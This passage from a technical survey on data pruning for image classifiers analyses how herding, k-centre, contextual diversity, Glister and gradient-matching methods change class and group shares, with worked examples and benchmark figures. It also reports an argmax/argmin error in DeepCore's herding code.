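The first rare point is therefore the 17th pick. More generally, if a group with share p lies at a distance D from the common points, the full average is pD away from them, and one rare point among T picks moves the subset's average by D/T. Herding picks the rare point when D/T < 2pD, which means T > 1/(2p). The distance cancels out, so moving the rare points from 10 to 1,000 wouldn't make herding pick one any sooner.

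Herding adds the m-th rare point once T exceeds (2m − 1)/(2p), so it keeps pT rare points, rounded to the nearest whole number.

K-centre selects a rare point much sooner. Its first pick will probably be a common point at 0, and its second is then a rare point at 10, the farthest away. If it starts at 10, its second pick is a common point. Either way, two picks reduce the covering radius to zero. All remaining points then tie, so the rest of the subset depends on how the code breaks ties.

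| Subset size | Rare points, herding | Rare points, k-centre | Chance that a random subset has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 94% |
| 16 | 0 | at least 1 | 59% |
| 17 | 1 | at least 1 | 57% |
| 51 | 2 | at least 1 | 11% |
| 84 | 3 | at least 1 | 0.3% |

A random subset of 16 contains none of the rare points 59% of the time, while a herded subset of that size never contains any. Above the threshold, herding includes rare points more reliably than random selection does. In a dataset of 10,000 with the same two positions and shares, a herded subset of 100 contains exactly 3 rare examples. A random subset of 100 also contains 3 on average, but with a standard deviation of 1.7, and about one in twenty such subsets contains none.

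The threshold matters most when herding runs within each class and keeps very little. At a density of 0.01 on ImageNet, herding keeps about 13 photographs per class. If a class consisted of two tight clusters, herding would keep nothing from the smaller one unless it made up more than about 3.8% of the class.

Real embeddings are more spread out, which can make herding do worse. Suppose the 97 common points are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and the rare ones lie at 8, 10 and 12. The average is now 0.785, which falls inside the common range. Herding can match it by choosing common points on either side, so its first 50 picks contain no rare points. A random subset of 50 would miss all three only 12% of the time. Matching the average without the rare group is harder in an embedding with hundreds of dimensions, but herding still isn't guaranteed to include the group.

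K-centre goes to the opposite extreme on the same data. Starting from any common point, it picks the three rare points next, in the order 12, 8, 10. A subset of ten therefore contains all three, which raises their share from 3% to 30%.

### Contextual diversity

*Contextual Diversity for Active Learning* (Agarwal, Arora and colleagues, 2020) keeps the k-centre algorithm but changes the distance. It focuses mainly on semantic segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel. Labelling images by hand for this task is slow, so the choice of images matters.

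A network's prediction for an object depends partly on what surrounds it. The network may give some probability to "fence" when a pedestrian is in front of a fence, and to "bicycle" when a pedestrian is beside a bicycle. Agarwal and colleagues wanted to select pictures with different confusions of this kind, so that the training data would show each object in varied surroundings.

For each image and each class c, the method finds all regions that the network predicts as c. In segmentation a region is a pixel. It averages their probability vectors, giving more weight to uncertain regions, to obtain a mixture Pᶜ. It then compares two images by how much their mixtures differ:

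d = Σ꜀ ½ [KL(P₁ᶜ ‖ P₂ᶜ) + KL(P₂ᶜ ‖ P₁ᶜ)]

where KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₖ Pₖ ln(Pₖ/Qₖ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The outer sum includes a class only if the network predicts it somewhere in both images.

Suppose the mixture for "pedestrian" is 0.8 pedestrian, 0.15 fence and 0.05 bicycle in one image, and 0.8 pedestrian, 0.05 fence and 0.15 bicycle in another. The distance between the images is 0.11 because the remaining probability is split differently between fence and bicycle. A score based only on the network's confidence in the pedestrian would be the same for both images.

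Classes that the network seldom predicts contribute to few of these distances. If it labels every pole as part of a building, the class "pole" adds nothing to the sum, and poles can affect a picture's distance from other pictures only by changing the mixture for "building". Agarwal and colleagues assume that a large enough pool will contain at least one region predicted as each class, but this may not hold for a rare class and a weak query model.

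In one of their experiments, they used reinforcement learning to train a selection policy and summed the diversity reward over only some classes. Including "person" substantially improved segmentation of people, with a marginal gain overall. Including "person" and "vegetation" substantially improved segmentation of both classes. A class that drops out of the sum because the model never predicts it would presumably miss this benefit.

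The reinforcement-learning version also has some protection against class imbalance. For segmentation, its reward includes the sum over classes of log(n꜀/λ), where n꜀ is the number of selected regions predicted as class c and λ is a chosen constant. This term, which the k-centre version lacks, penalises a selection in which some class is nearly absent. But the term counts predicted classes, not true labels, so a pole that the network misclassifies as a building counts as a building.

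The formula above needs a further change for classification, where the whole photograph is a single region with one predicted class. Two photographs with different predicted classes have no class in common, so the formula sets the distance between them to zero. If k-centre started with a photograph that the model predicts as "cat", it would treat every photograph predicted as "dog" as already covered, and would keep choosing predicted cats until none were left.

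DeepCore, the code that Zhao (2023) published, avoids this problem because its version of contextual diversity compares the full probability vectors of any two photographs, whether or not they share a predicted class. A class that the model never predicts can therefore still affect the selection. Suppose a two-class model gives class B a probability of 0.05 on ordinary A photographs and 0.3 on B photographs. It never predicts B, but the distance between the two kinds of photograph is 0.26, so k-centre can tell them apart. If the model gives B a probability of 0.05 on both, the distance is zero and k-centre cannot distinguish them.

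This distance also favours uncertain pictures. With two classes, the probabilities (0.999, 0.001) and (0.001, 0.999) are 6.9 apart, while (0.999, 0.001) and (0.99, 0.01) are only 0.01 apart. Once k-centre has chosen one confident picture from each predicted class, any other confident picture is very close to one already chosen, so it chooses ambiguous pictures next. If it runs on the whole dataset, it may keep only a few examples of an easy class and many of a confusing one.

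The accuracy figures fit this explanation. Guo and colleagues also tested a rule that keeps the pictures on which the model is least confident. With 10% of CIFAR-10, this rule gave 57.6% accuracy and contextual diversity gave 58.8%. With 10% of ImageNet, the figures were 44.5% and 43.8%. We would expect similar accuracy if both methods mostly chose uncertain pictures, though it doesn't prove that they chose similar ones.

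Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't make full use of spatial context when the whole image is one region. They designed it mainly to use that context, so the version in pruning benchmarks has lost much of its original purpose.

### Outliers and dense classes

K-centre does not account for how many examples lie around a point, so each class's share of the selected examples depends on how much of the feature space the class occupies, not on how many examples it has.

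K-centre spaces its choices roughly evenly. If the 900 examples of A in the earlier dataset are spread evenly over a line of length 1, and the 100 examples of B over a separate line of length 3, a k-centre subset of 40 contains about 10 of A and 30 of B. B's share rises from 10% to about 75%. If the lengths were swapped, the subset would contain about 30 of A and 10 of B, and B's share would still rise to about 25%. K-centre reduces B's share below the original 10% only if B occupies less than a tenth of the total length.

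An easy class is likely to lose share in this way, because a well-trained network tends to place the examples of a class it recognises close together. A hard or varied class takes up more space and gains share. Classes with many wrongly labelled or damaged images also gain share if those images land far from everything else.

Fixing the number of examples per class prevents these shifts between classes, but k-centre still favours outliers within each one. Guo and colleagues used equal numbers per class throughout their tests, so differences in accuracy reflect only which examples each method chose:

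| Data kept | Random | K-centre | Contextual diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 64.5% | 51.4% | 38.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 75.7% | 75.8% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 30% | 90.2% | 90.9% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 93.3% | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| ImageNet, 5% | 40.1% | 27.4% | 25.8% |
| ImageNet, 10% | 52.1% | 44.8% | 43.8% |
| ImageNet, 30% | 64.1% | 62.1% | 62.1% |

Hardest-first selection follows a similar pattern, doing badly in the smallest subsets and catching up as they grow. Liu and Han also found that k-centre's ImageNet choices lay farther than average from the centres of their classes. Among 11 methods on Tiny ImageNet, k-centre had an average rank of 7.1, against 3.6 for random pruning. When they replaced the usual network with a small vision transformer, a different type of image model, k-centre's average rank worsened to 10.1.

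High-dimensional embeddings may add to the problem. Agarwal and colleagues point out that Euclidean distance becomes less informative as the number of dimensions grows, because the distances between pairs of points become more similar. The "farthest" example may then be only slightly farther away than thousands of others.

### Groups that the embedding hides

These methods can respond to a group only if its members occupy different positions in feature space from other examples. Suppose the query model ignores some attribute, so that examples with and without it have identical embeddings. Herding can swap one for the other without changing the average, and in k-centre, selecting either one fully covers the other. If ties are broken at random, the group keeps its share of that region on average, as it would under random pruning, but there is no guarantee that any of its members will be selected.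 If k-centre keeps a smaller fraction of the examples in that region, it also keeps a smaller fraction of the group on average.

Whether selection misses a group can depend on whether it runs on the whole dataset or within each class. On Waterbirds, a query model that relies on the background will place a waterbird on land among the landbirds on land. If k-centre runs on the whole dataset, it treats the waterbird as covered once it has chosen a nearby landbird. If it runs within the waterbird class, it picks the same picture early, because nearly all the others show water and are far away in feature space. Like EL2N, though, k-centre can't distinguish this picture from a landbird on land mislabelled as a waterbird, and would pick that just as early.

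Sener and Savarese's bound doesn't remove this difficulty. A small δ guarantees that every example, including every member of a small group, has a chosen neighbour close by, but that neighbour may belong to another group or even another class. The bound assumes that class probabilities change only gradually with position, and an embedding that puts waterbirds and landbirds in the same place has lost the information needed to separate them.

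### The error in DeepCore's herding code

Many published herding results come from a different method than the one above. Liu and Han found that DeepCore's code calculates the correct target, Tμ − S, but adds the remaining example farthest from it instead of the nearest. The cause is one word in Zhao's code, which calls argmax (the largest distance) where it should call argmin (the smallest).

Each wrong pick leads to another. In the example with 97 points at 0 and 3 at 10, the first target is 0.3, and the farthest point is at 10. The code adds that point and calculates a new target of 0.6 − 10 = −9.4. The new target is correctly low, because the subset's average is now much too high. But the farthest point from −9.4 is another one at 10, so the code adds that, and then the third. Correct herding takes no rare points in its first 16 picks, while the faulty version takes all three in its first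 three. In a subset of ten, the rare share is 30% instead of zero.

K-centre also tends to select outliers, but it spreads them out, because each choice makes its neighbours less likely to be chosen. In the faulty herding code, by contrast, each extreme choice moves the target farther away in the opposite direction, which makes other examples on the same extreme side more likely to be chosen. The subset can end up representing one unusual edge of a class.

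Liu and Han corrected this line and changed nothing else. With 10% of CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 66.36% to 72.24%, averaged over three runs, which is about the same as the 72.76% they measured for random pruning in a separate set of runs. The corrected method compared better on larger datasets. It had the highest accuracy of any method tested on 10% of ImageNet, and led by more than three points on 5% and 10% of Tiny ImageNet. Its average rank on Tiny ImageNet was 1.6 out of 11, the best of any method.

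By contrast, Guo and colleagues had found herding much less accurate than random selection. With 10% of the data kept, herding gave 63.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 28.1% on ImageNet, against 75.7% and 52.1% for random selection. They attributed its weakness to the embedding and suggested that herding might improve with a fully trained query model. They had trained theirs for only 10 epochs, so this may have contributed. But the coding error explains most of the gap more convincingly, especially since herding trailed random selection even with 60% of CIFAR-10 kept, where most other methods matched or beat random selection.

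Any study that used DeepCore's herding code without the correction should be re-examined. Its accuracy figures probably make herding seem worse than it is. Its figures for class or group shares may be wrong in direction as well as size, because the faulty code favours the isolated examples that correct herding tends to pick later. Studies with their own implementation don't have this problem, so readers should check which code a paper used and whether it picks the nearest or the farthest example.

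Liu and Han have released the list of examples chosen in each of their 1,674 runs, so researchers can examine what corrected herding keeps without repeating the selection. Because those runs fix the number of examples per class, researchers can use the lists to study which kinds of picture herding keeps within a class, but not how it would divide a subset between classes without that constraint.

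## Selection by validation performance: Glister

Glister looks for the training examples that most improve the model's performance on a second set of labelled examples, the validation set. Killamsetty, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2020) proposed the method in *GLISTER* to shorten training and to cope with class imbalance and wrong labels. Difficulty scores, by contrast, depend on how a query model handles the training examples, and herding and k-centre depend on where those examples lie in feature space.

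### The objective and its approximations

Let U be the training set, V the validation set and k the number of examples to keep. LL(θ, S) is the log-likelihood, the sum of the log probabilities that a model with parameters θ gives to the correct labels in S. Glister's problem has two levels:

inner level: θ*(S) = argmax over θ of LL(θ, S)

outer level: choose S ⊆ U, with |S| ≤ k, to maximise LL(θ*(S), V)

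The inner level trains a model on a candidate subset, and the outer level compares the trained models on the validation set. For a neural network, an exact solution would require training a new model for every candidate subset. Killamsetty and colleagues therefore replace the full training run with a single gradient step from the current parameters:

θ_S = θ + η Σⱼ gⱼ

where j runs over S, gⱼ is the gradient of the log-likelihood of example j, and η is the learning rate. Finding the best subset is still NP-hard after this change, so they add examples greedily. To avoid re-evaluating the validation set for every candidate, they estimate the effect of adding example e with a first-order Taylor approximation:

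gain(e) ≈ η gₑ · v

where v is the gradient of the validation log-likelihood at θ_S. For comparing examples, it doesn't matter whether v is a sum or an average over the validation set. A round of selection goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of every training example at the current parameters, and the validation gradient v.
2. Add the example whose gradient has the largest inner product with v.
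3. Move the parameters by that example's gradient step and recompute v. The training gradients stay as they were.
4. Repeat until the subset has k examples.

To save time, Glister uses only the gradients of the network's last layer. For small networks, it also recomputes v less often, adding about 33 examples between updates.

The inner product equals the length of gₑ times the length of v times the cosine of the angle between them. GraNd measures only the length of gₑ. Like GraNd, Glister therefore tends to choose hard examples, but only those that move the model in a direction that helps on the validation set. In tests on artificial two-dimensional data, the examples it chose lay close to the boundary between classes.

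The original method repeats the selection every 20 epochs during training. To get one fixed subset for data pruning, a user can run the selection once with the parameters of a query model. The published accuracies come from the repeated version, so they aren't comparable with those of the one-off methods in earlier sections. Killamsetty and colleagues trained on 10% of CIFAR-10 at a time, which was six times faster than training on the full data and lowered accuracy by only 3%. But they trained for 150 epochs, so the network could train on several different subsets.

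### How the validation mix affects the choice

Suppose that every example in group A has the gradient (1, 0) and every example in group B has the gradient (−0.5, 1). If the validation set is 90% A and 10% B, its average gradient is

v = 0.9 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (−0.5, 1) = (0.85, 0.1)

Leaving out the common factor η, the gains are:

| Validation set | v | Gain from an A | Gain from a B |
|---|---|---|---|
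| 90% A, 10% B | (0.85, 0.1) | 0.85 | −0.325 |
| 50% A, 50% B | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.375 |

Glister passes over B with the first validation set but selects a B example first with the balanced one, although the training examples and the model are the same. B's gain is positive only if B makes up more than 29% of the validation set, and it exceeds A's only above 46%.

Each gain is a weighted average of the effects on the two groups. To first order, a step on an A example raises the log-likelihood of A by 1 and lowers that of B by 0.5, because the two gradients partly oppose each other. If A makes up 90% of the validation set, the average is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85. Killamsetty and colleagues prove that the validation loss falls with every training step if the subset's gradient stays similar in direction to the validation gradient and the learning rate is small enough. But because this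 loss is an average over both groups, it can fall while the loss on B rises.

The same effect appears in CORDS, the authors' software toolkit, which can restrict the gradients to the bias terms of the output layer. An example's loss gradient is then its error vector p − y, whose length EL2N measures. For each class, the average validation gradient is the class's mean predicted probability minus its share of the validation set.

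Suppose a two-class model is trained on 90% A and 10% B, and on a balanced validation set it gives A an average probability of 0.7 and B 0.3. The validation gradient is (0.2, −0.2). An A example with an error of (−a, a) has a gain of −0.4a, and a B example with an error of (b, −b) has a gain of 0.4b. Every B example therefore ranks above every A example, and the B example the model gets most wrong ranks first. If the validation set had the same mix as the training set, the average probabilities would probably be close to 0.9 and 0.1. The validation gradient would then be close to zero, and neither class would have much of an advantage.

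Like EL2N, this restricted version can't tell a waterbird on land from a landbird mislabelled as a waterbird. Including the last layer's weights in the gradient makes the gain depend on the embedding too, which helps only if the embedding separates the two birds.

### What changes after the first step

These gains apply only to the first pick. As the subset grows, the simulated parameters move and the validation gradient changes. Suppose that, with the 90/10 validation set, the first picks from A have reduced A's validation gradient to a tenth of its original size and left B's unchanged. Then

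v = 0.9 × (0.1, 0) + 0.1 × (−0.5, 1) = (0.04, 0.1)

The gain is now 0.04 for another A and 0.08 for a B, so Glister picks a B. The switch from A to B happens once A's validation gradient has shrunk to about 13% of its starting size. It may happen sooner, because the steps on A also make the model worse on B, which would probably increase B's gradient.

With the balanced validation set, B comes first, but A overtakes it once B's validation gradient has shrunk by only about 14%. The subset therefore includes both groups, in shares that depend on how quickly the loss on each group falls, so a balanced validation set doesn't guarantee a balanced subset.

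They also depend on how often the code recomputes v. One setting in CORDS splits the selection into 15 rounds by default. For a subset of 1,500, each round adds the 100 examples with the highest gains and then updates v. If all members of a group had the same gradient, as in the example, the first 100 would all come from one group.

Killamsetty and colleagues also prove that the greedy algorithm comes within a constant factor of the best subset for several losses, with a weaker guarantee for cross-entropy. These guarantees apply to the one-step objective (shifted by a constant), so they don't show that the subset is close to the best one for a full training run.

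### The class-imbalance experiments

To test Glister on imbalanced data, Killamsetty and colleagues removed 90% of the examples from 30% of the classes in each training set. In CIFAR-10, this leaves three rare classes with about 1.4% of the training data each and seven common ones with about 13.7% each. They kept the validation set balanced. They compared Glister with several methods, including CRAIG, which tries to reproduce the gradient of the full training set, and a random baseline designed to match the validation set's class shares.

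On CIFAR-10, the best version of Glister beat the other methods by around 7% in accuracy with subsets of 30% and 50%. This version fills 10% of the subset with random examples to avoid fitting the validation set too closely. Glister also beat the baselines on MNIST and on DNA, a small dataset with three classes.

The result supports the idea that a balanced validation set can correct for an imbalanced training set, but some of the gain could come from choosing better examples within each class. The published results include only overall accuracy, not the number of examples kept from each class or the accuracy on the rare classes.

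The small number of rare examples also limited how far any method could correct the imbalance. If a subset contains 30% of the remaining CIFAR-10 data and includes every rare example, each rare class still makes up only about 4.6% of it. At 50%, the limit is 2.7%. The random baseline could therefore have been balanced at these sizes only if it repeated pictures. If it didn't, the comparison with Glister is less clear than the description suggests.

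The balanced validation set was a large advantage. CIFAR-10 doesn't come with one, and in such cases Killamsetty and colleagues normally set aside 10% of the training data, which is about 500 pictures per class. If they did this before removing pictures from the rare classes, the validation set had more pictures of each rare class than the training set, which had roughly 450. Someone with real long-tailed data would have to find those validation pictures, and might get better results by training on them.

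Unless it is deliberately balanced, the validation set usually has the same mix as the training data. *Efficient Data Subset Selection to Generalize Training Across Models* (2024), for example, used 10% of the training data as the validation set when comparing Glister with other methods. In a random split of this size, a class with 50 examples would contribute only about five to the validation set, so the gradient for that class would be very noisy.

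Balancing the classes doesn't balance the groups within them. If a validation set for Waterbirds contains equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, but only 5% of the waterbirds are on land, then waterbirds on land make up 2.5% of the set and have little influence on its gradient. Using equal numbers from all four groups would raise their share to 25%. Glister would need group labels only for the validation set, because it can compute a training example's gain without knowing the example's group.

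A user can also choose the validation set to favour certain data. *PRISM* (2021) describes how to apply Glister with a target set in place of a general validation set. Killamsetty and colleagues tested a related case on artificial data by shifting the validation and test points away from the training points. Glister reduced the validation and test losses more effectively than random selection or CRAIG.

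### Label noise

Clean validation data can help Glister reject mislabelled examples. Suppose a picture of class A is mislabelled B, and the model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3. The picture's error is (0.7, −0.7). A correctly labelled validation picture of A with the same prediction has an error of (−0.3, 0.3). The inner product of the errors is −0.42, so if the pictures' embeddings are also similar, training on the mislabelled picture would make the model worse on the validation picture. EL2N would instead favour the mislabelled picture because its error is large.

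Killamsetty and colleagues tested this by changing the labels of 30% of the training examples and keeping the validation labels clean. On DNA, Glister beat the other selection methods by more than 10% and also beat training on all the noisy data. DNA has only 1,400 training examples and a separate validation set of 600, so Glister had an unusually large amount of clean data. With 80% of the labels changed, Glister again beat the other selection methods on several small datasets.

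### When the code fixes the class shares

The validation mix can affect class shares only if Glister selects from all classes together, as it does in the CORDS mode that runs it over the whole training set. CORDS also has a "PerClass" mode, which selects separately within each class and keeps a number of examples proportional to the class's share of the training data. In this mode, the validation examples affect only which members of each class are kept. For the earlier dataset with 900 examples of A and 100 of B, a density of 0.5 keeps 450 of A and 50 of B, however balanced the validation set is.

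A third mode, "PerBatch", selects whole minibatches. If the batches are random, each has roughly the original class mix, so choosing among them can't change the class shares much. A study that reports class shares for Glister therefore needs to state which mode it used.

### Gradient matching

Gradient-matching methods choose examples whose combined gradient is close to a target gradient. The target is usually the gradient of the full training set, so the chosen examples keep the training set's proportions.

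*Coresets for Data-efficient Training of Machine Learning Models* (Mirzasoleiman, Bilmes and Leskovec, 2019) introduced CRAIG, which looks for a small set of examples such that every training example has a chosen one with a similar gradient. CRAIG weights each chosen example by the number of training examples it represents. In their classification experiments, Mirzasoleiman and colleagues ran CRAIG separately within each class and preserved the original class ratios. For example, with 900 training examples of class A and 100 of class B, the weights add up to 900 for A and 100 for B.

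GradMatch (Killamsetty, Sivasubramanian and colleagues, *GRAD-MATCH*, 2021) instead adjusts the weights to bring the weighted sum of gradients as close as possible to the target. It repeatedly adds the example that best fits the part of the target still unexplained, recalculating all the weights each time. It also penalizes large weights.

In the two-gradient example, the target is (0.85, 0.1) if the training set is 90% A and 10% B. Without the penalty, GradMatch first picks an A with a weight of 0.85, which leaves a remainder of (0, 0.1). Another A can't reduce the remainder, so GradMatch picks a B next. The new weights are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, which reproduce the target exactly. B enters the subset much earlier than in Glister, but its weight keeps its influence at the original 10%. Training without the weights would give the two examples equal influence.

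GradMatch can also match the validation gradient, and its developers use this option for imbalanced data. They repeated the CIFAR-10 and MNIST imbalance tests with a clean validation set and found that versions of GradMatch beat Glister in every case except the 30% subset of MNIST. Switching from the training gradient to a balanced validation gradient changes which classes the method favours, as it does in Glister.

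The validation examples also need to be separate from the training candidates. *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026), which studies data selection for fine-tuning language models, examines methods that score each example by comparing its gradient with the average gradient of its own batch. Because this average includes the example itself, the example's score rises by its squared gradient length divided by the batch size. In a batch of 32, an example with a gradient of length 10 gets a bonus of about 3, against 0.03 for one of length 1. Noisy examples often have long gradients, so these methods tend to select them. The paper's remedy is to leave each example out of the average used to score it.

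Liu and Han included CRAIG and GradMatch, but not Glister, in their benchmark. Both methods lost the comparisons at fixed time budgets mentioned earlier, even though Liu and Han did not count the methods' selection time toward the budget. They left both methods out of the ImageNet tests because the methods' computation grows with the square of the number of examples in each class.

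## How pruning changes class shares

Few pruning studies report how many examples they kept from each class. Most report only accuracy, and many fix the class counts in advance. In balanced data, all classes start with the same number of examples, so any inequality after pruning comes from the method. In long-tailed data, class sizes already differ before pruning, which can widen or narrow the differences.

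### Balanced data

Vysogorets and colleagues made the broadest comparison, pruning CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet with EL2N, GraNd, forgetting, dynamic uncertainty, k-centre and random selection. They always kept the highest-scoring examples, which are the hardest under EL2N, GraNd and forgetting but not under dynamic uncertainty. They ran k-centre on the whole dataset at once, without using the labels. They set no limit on how many examples any method could remove from a class.

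They then compared each class's retention rate with the accuracy on that class of a model trained on all the data. EL2N, GraNd, forgetting and k-centre tended to keep a larger fraction of hard classes than of easy ones. Forgetting followed this pattern most closely, yet at low densities its subsets were more balanced than those of EL2N and GraNd. Both can be true because the pattern was measured by a correlation, which doesn't depend on how far apart the retention rates are. For example, if three classes have accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50%, retention rates of 28%, 30% and 32% have a perfect negative correlation with accuracy but hardly change the class shares. Rates of 10%, 50% and 30% have a correlation of only −0.5 but change the shares a lot.

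By contrast, at low densities dynamic uncertainty removed the most examples from the classes with the lowest accuracy. At a density of 0.1, it removed some CIFAR-100 classes entirely, whereas a random subset of that size has about 50 pictures of every class. The query model had presumably hardly learned the lost classes.

Dynamic uncertainty was arguably the best of the methods by average accuracy on CIFAR-100 with VGG-19 and on ImageNet with ResNet-50, but Vysogorets and colleagues found that it failed badly on every measure of equality between classes. A method can remove a hard class with little loss of average accuracy. Suppose that a model trained on a random tenth of CIFAR-100 would recognise 10% of the test pictures in some hard class. Removing that class lowers average accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and frees 50 places in the training set for classes that the model can learn more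 easily.

Dropping hard classes doesn't reliably improve average accuracy, though. In *UNSEEN*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also tested dynamic uncertainty on ImageNet. With half the data kept, it gave 66.39% accuracy, against 71.07% for random pruning. He and colleagues had found it about three points better than random pruning with the same share of data kept. Differences in training set-up may explain the disagreement.

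Pruning by EL2N also unbalances CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. In *Non-Uniform Class-Wise Coreset Selection*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) kept the hardest examples by EL2N score, which left very unequal numbers of examples in each class. Average difficulty differed considerably between classes, both by EL2N and by a second difficulty score.

### What happens to the weakest class

Vysogorets and colleagues published average and worst-class accuracy for three of the methods. Each cell in the table shows the average followed by the worst-class accuracy, in per cent. GraNd and forgetting kept the hardest examples.

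| Density | Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full data | 92.8 / 84.8 | 70.0 / 35.8 | 61.6 / 17.8 |
| 0.8 | Random | 91.7 / 82.2 | 68.2 / 33.0 | 59.7 / 17.3 |
| 0.8 | GraNd | 92.7 / 85.1 | 69.3 / 39.0 | 60.0 / 15.8 |
| 0.8 | Forgetting | 92.4 / 85.0 | 69.4 / 33.3 | 60.2 / 15.2 |
| 0.5 | Random | 89.6 / 80.1 | 64.8 / 30.1 | 53.6 / 10.0 |
| 0.5 | GraNd | 91.9 / 83.6 | 58.5 / 31.7 | 48.7 / 12.4 |
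| 0.5 | Forgetting | 91.5 / 84.2 | 65.2 / 34.0 | 48.1 / 9.5 |
| 0.3 | Random | 86.8 / 75.5 | 59.1 / 24.7 | 47.8 / 8.7 |
| 0.3 | GraNd | 87.6 / 77.0 | 40.4 / 12.3 | 30.4 / 1.0 |
| 0.3 | Forgetting | 87.2 / 79.1 | 56.1 / 26.3 | 25.9 / 1.0 |

Random pruning leaves class shares unchanged on average, so its results show the effect of training on fewer examples. At a density of 0.3 on CIFAR-100, average accuracy fell by 10.9 points, less than a sixth of its original value, while worst-class accuracy fell by 11.1 points, nearly a third.

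GraNd did much worse at that density. Its worst class reached only 12.3%, half the figure for random pruning, even though GraNd tends to keep more examples from hard classes. It's likely that either an easy class lost so many pictures that it became the worst one, or a hard class kept plenty of pictures but most were unsuitable for training. Unsuitable pictures can ruin a model even when the classes are perfectly balanced, as Liu and Han's EL2N subsets of CIFAR-10 showed.

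Measures of inequality can make this failure look like an improvement. With the full CIFAR-100 data, accuracy on the worst class is 34.2 points below the average. With GraNd at a density of 0.3, the gap shrinks to 28.1 points because the average has fallen further than the worst class. Vysogorets and colleagues describe EL2N and GraNd as having relatively low classification bias, meaning relatively small differences in accuracy between classes. A model that does badly on every class can also have small differences, so a gap between classes means little without the accuracies themselves.

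Both the density and the number of pictures left per class matter. On CIFAR-10, GraNd and forgetting beat random pruning on both measures even at a density of 0.3, which leaves an average of 1,500 pictures per class. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the same density leaves 150 per class, and GraNd's average is 17 to 19 points below random pruning's. This agrees with Sorscher and colleagues' earlier finding that keeping the hardest examples works only when data is plentiful.

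Small differences in worst-class accuracy mean little because each class has few test pictures. The researchers set half the test pictures aside for validation, which leaves about 50 for each CIFAR-100 class and about 25 for each Tiny ImageNet class. One picture changes a class's accuracy by about two points on CIFAR-100 and four on Tiny ImageNet. Averaging over three training runs reduces the randomness from training, but it doesn't add test pictures. Forgetting's lead of 1.6 points over random pruning at a density of 0.3 on CIFAR-100 amounts to less than one picture, and GraNd's deficit of 12.4 points amounts to about six.

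### Light pruning and weak classes

Pruning doesn't always lower accuracy on classes where a model does badly. *Classification Bias on a Data Diet* (Pote, Adnan and colleagues, 2023) studied EL2N, whose standard rule keeps the hardest examples. According to Vysogorets and colleagues' summary, the model was more accurate on these classes when trained on 80 to 90% of the examples than when trained on all of them.

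The table above partly supports this. At a density of 0.8, GraNd raised worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 35.8% to 39.0% with almost no loss in average accuracy, but that gain amounts to fewer than two test images per run. On CIFAR-10 the gain was only 0.3 points, and on Tiny ImageNet worst-class accuracy fell by two points. Light hardest-first pruning may help weak classes on some datasets, but the effect is probably small.

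We would expect pruning to help a hard class at first but not later, because a rising share of the data can't make up indefinitely for a falling number of examples. Suppose that pruning CIFAR-100 to a density of 0.8 removes mostly easy pictures, and that a hard class loses only 25 of its 500. Its share rises from 1% to about 1.2%. Competing classes have lost more pictures, so the model should be less likely to assign doubtful pictures to them. At a density of 0.3, the hard class would have only 300 pictures left even if its share had doubled to 2%.

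The result from Pote and colleagues is therefore consistent with the failures at low density. But an experiment that removes 10 or 20% of the data is poor evidence of what removing 70% will do.

### Scoring pictures the model hasn't seen

A query model can underestimate how hard a class is because it has already trained on the pictures it scores. Xu and colleagues scored pictures by the model's loss and found that 78% of CIFAR-100 pictures and more than 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures had scores close to zero. The network had fitted nearly everything, so pictures from hard classes looked almost as easy as the rest. The rankings were also unstable, with a correlation of only 0.43 between two otherwise identical runs on CIFAR-100.

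UNSEEN scores each picture using only models that weren't trained on it. It divides the training data at random into four parts, trains a model on each part, and uses that model to score the pictures in the other three. It keeps the pictures with the highest scores. The correlation between runs rose to 0.92.

The change also moved most pictures in the hardest class up the ranking, making them more likely to be kept, while most pictures in the easiest class moved down. As Xu and colleagues pruned more heavily, the variance in accuracy between classes grew quickly with the ordinary scores but stayed lower and more stable with UNSEEN. When they kept half of CIFAR-100, the UNSEEN scores raised average accuracy from 72.21% to 74.56%, compared with 72.37% for random pruning.

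Xu and colleagues attribute the better accuracy to giving hard classes greater priority. That could be right, but the scores also became far more repeatable, which should improve the choice of pictures within every class. Separating the two effects would require keeping the class counts from one set of scores and choosing the pictures with the other. The ranking analysis covers only the two extreme classes, so it shows the direction of the change but not its size across the whole dataset.

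The experiment explains why studies using the same score can find different class shares. A query model that has trained briefly, or hasn't trained on the examples it scores, makes many errors on hard classes. A model that has memorised the training set makes few errors on any class, and its ranking of examples depends more on chance.

### Long-tailed data

With long-tailed data, the outcome depends even more on which end of the ranking is kept. Zhang and colleagues started with a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10 and a network pretrained on ImageNet. They scored the images by EL2N and removed the hardest 20%. The smallest class kept 58% of its images, while the largest kept 91%.

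Someone who kept only the hardest 20% would have kept exactly the pictures that they removed, so the retention rates for that rule follow by subtraction:

| Class | Retention, hardest 20% dropped | Ratio of shares | Retention, only hardest 20% kept | Ratio of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 58% | 0.73 | 42% | 2.1 |
| Largest | 91% | 1.14 | 9% | 0.45 |

If the largest class had started with 100 times as many pictures as the smallest, dropping the hardest fifth of all pictures would have raised that ratio to about 157. Keeping only the hardest fifth would have lowered it to about 21. The smallest class would then have had more than twice its original share of the data, but fewer pictures than if the hardest fifth had been dropped.

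Zhang and colleagues chose the rule that drops hard examples because several leading methods use it for moderate or heavy pruning. Researchers have tested those methods mainly on balanced data, where the rule helps remove label errors. On a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, classes with few images tended to have higher average EL2N difficulty scores, so the rule can remove much of a small class.

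### When large classes are the hard ones

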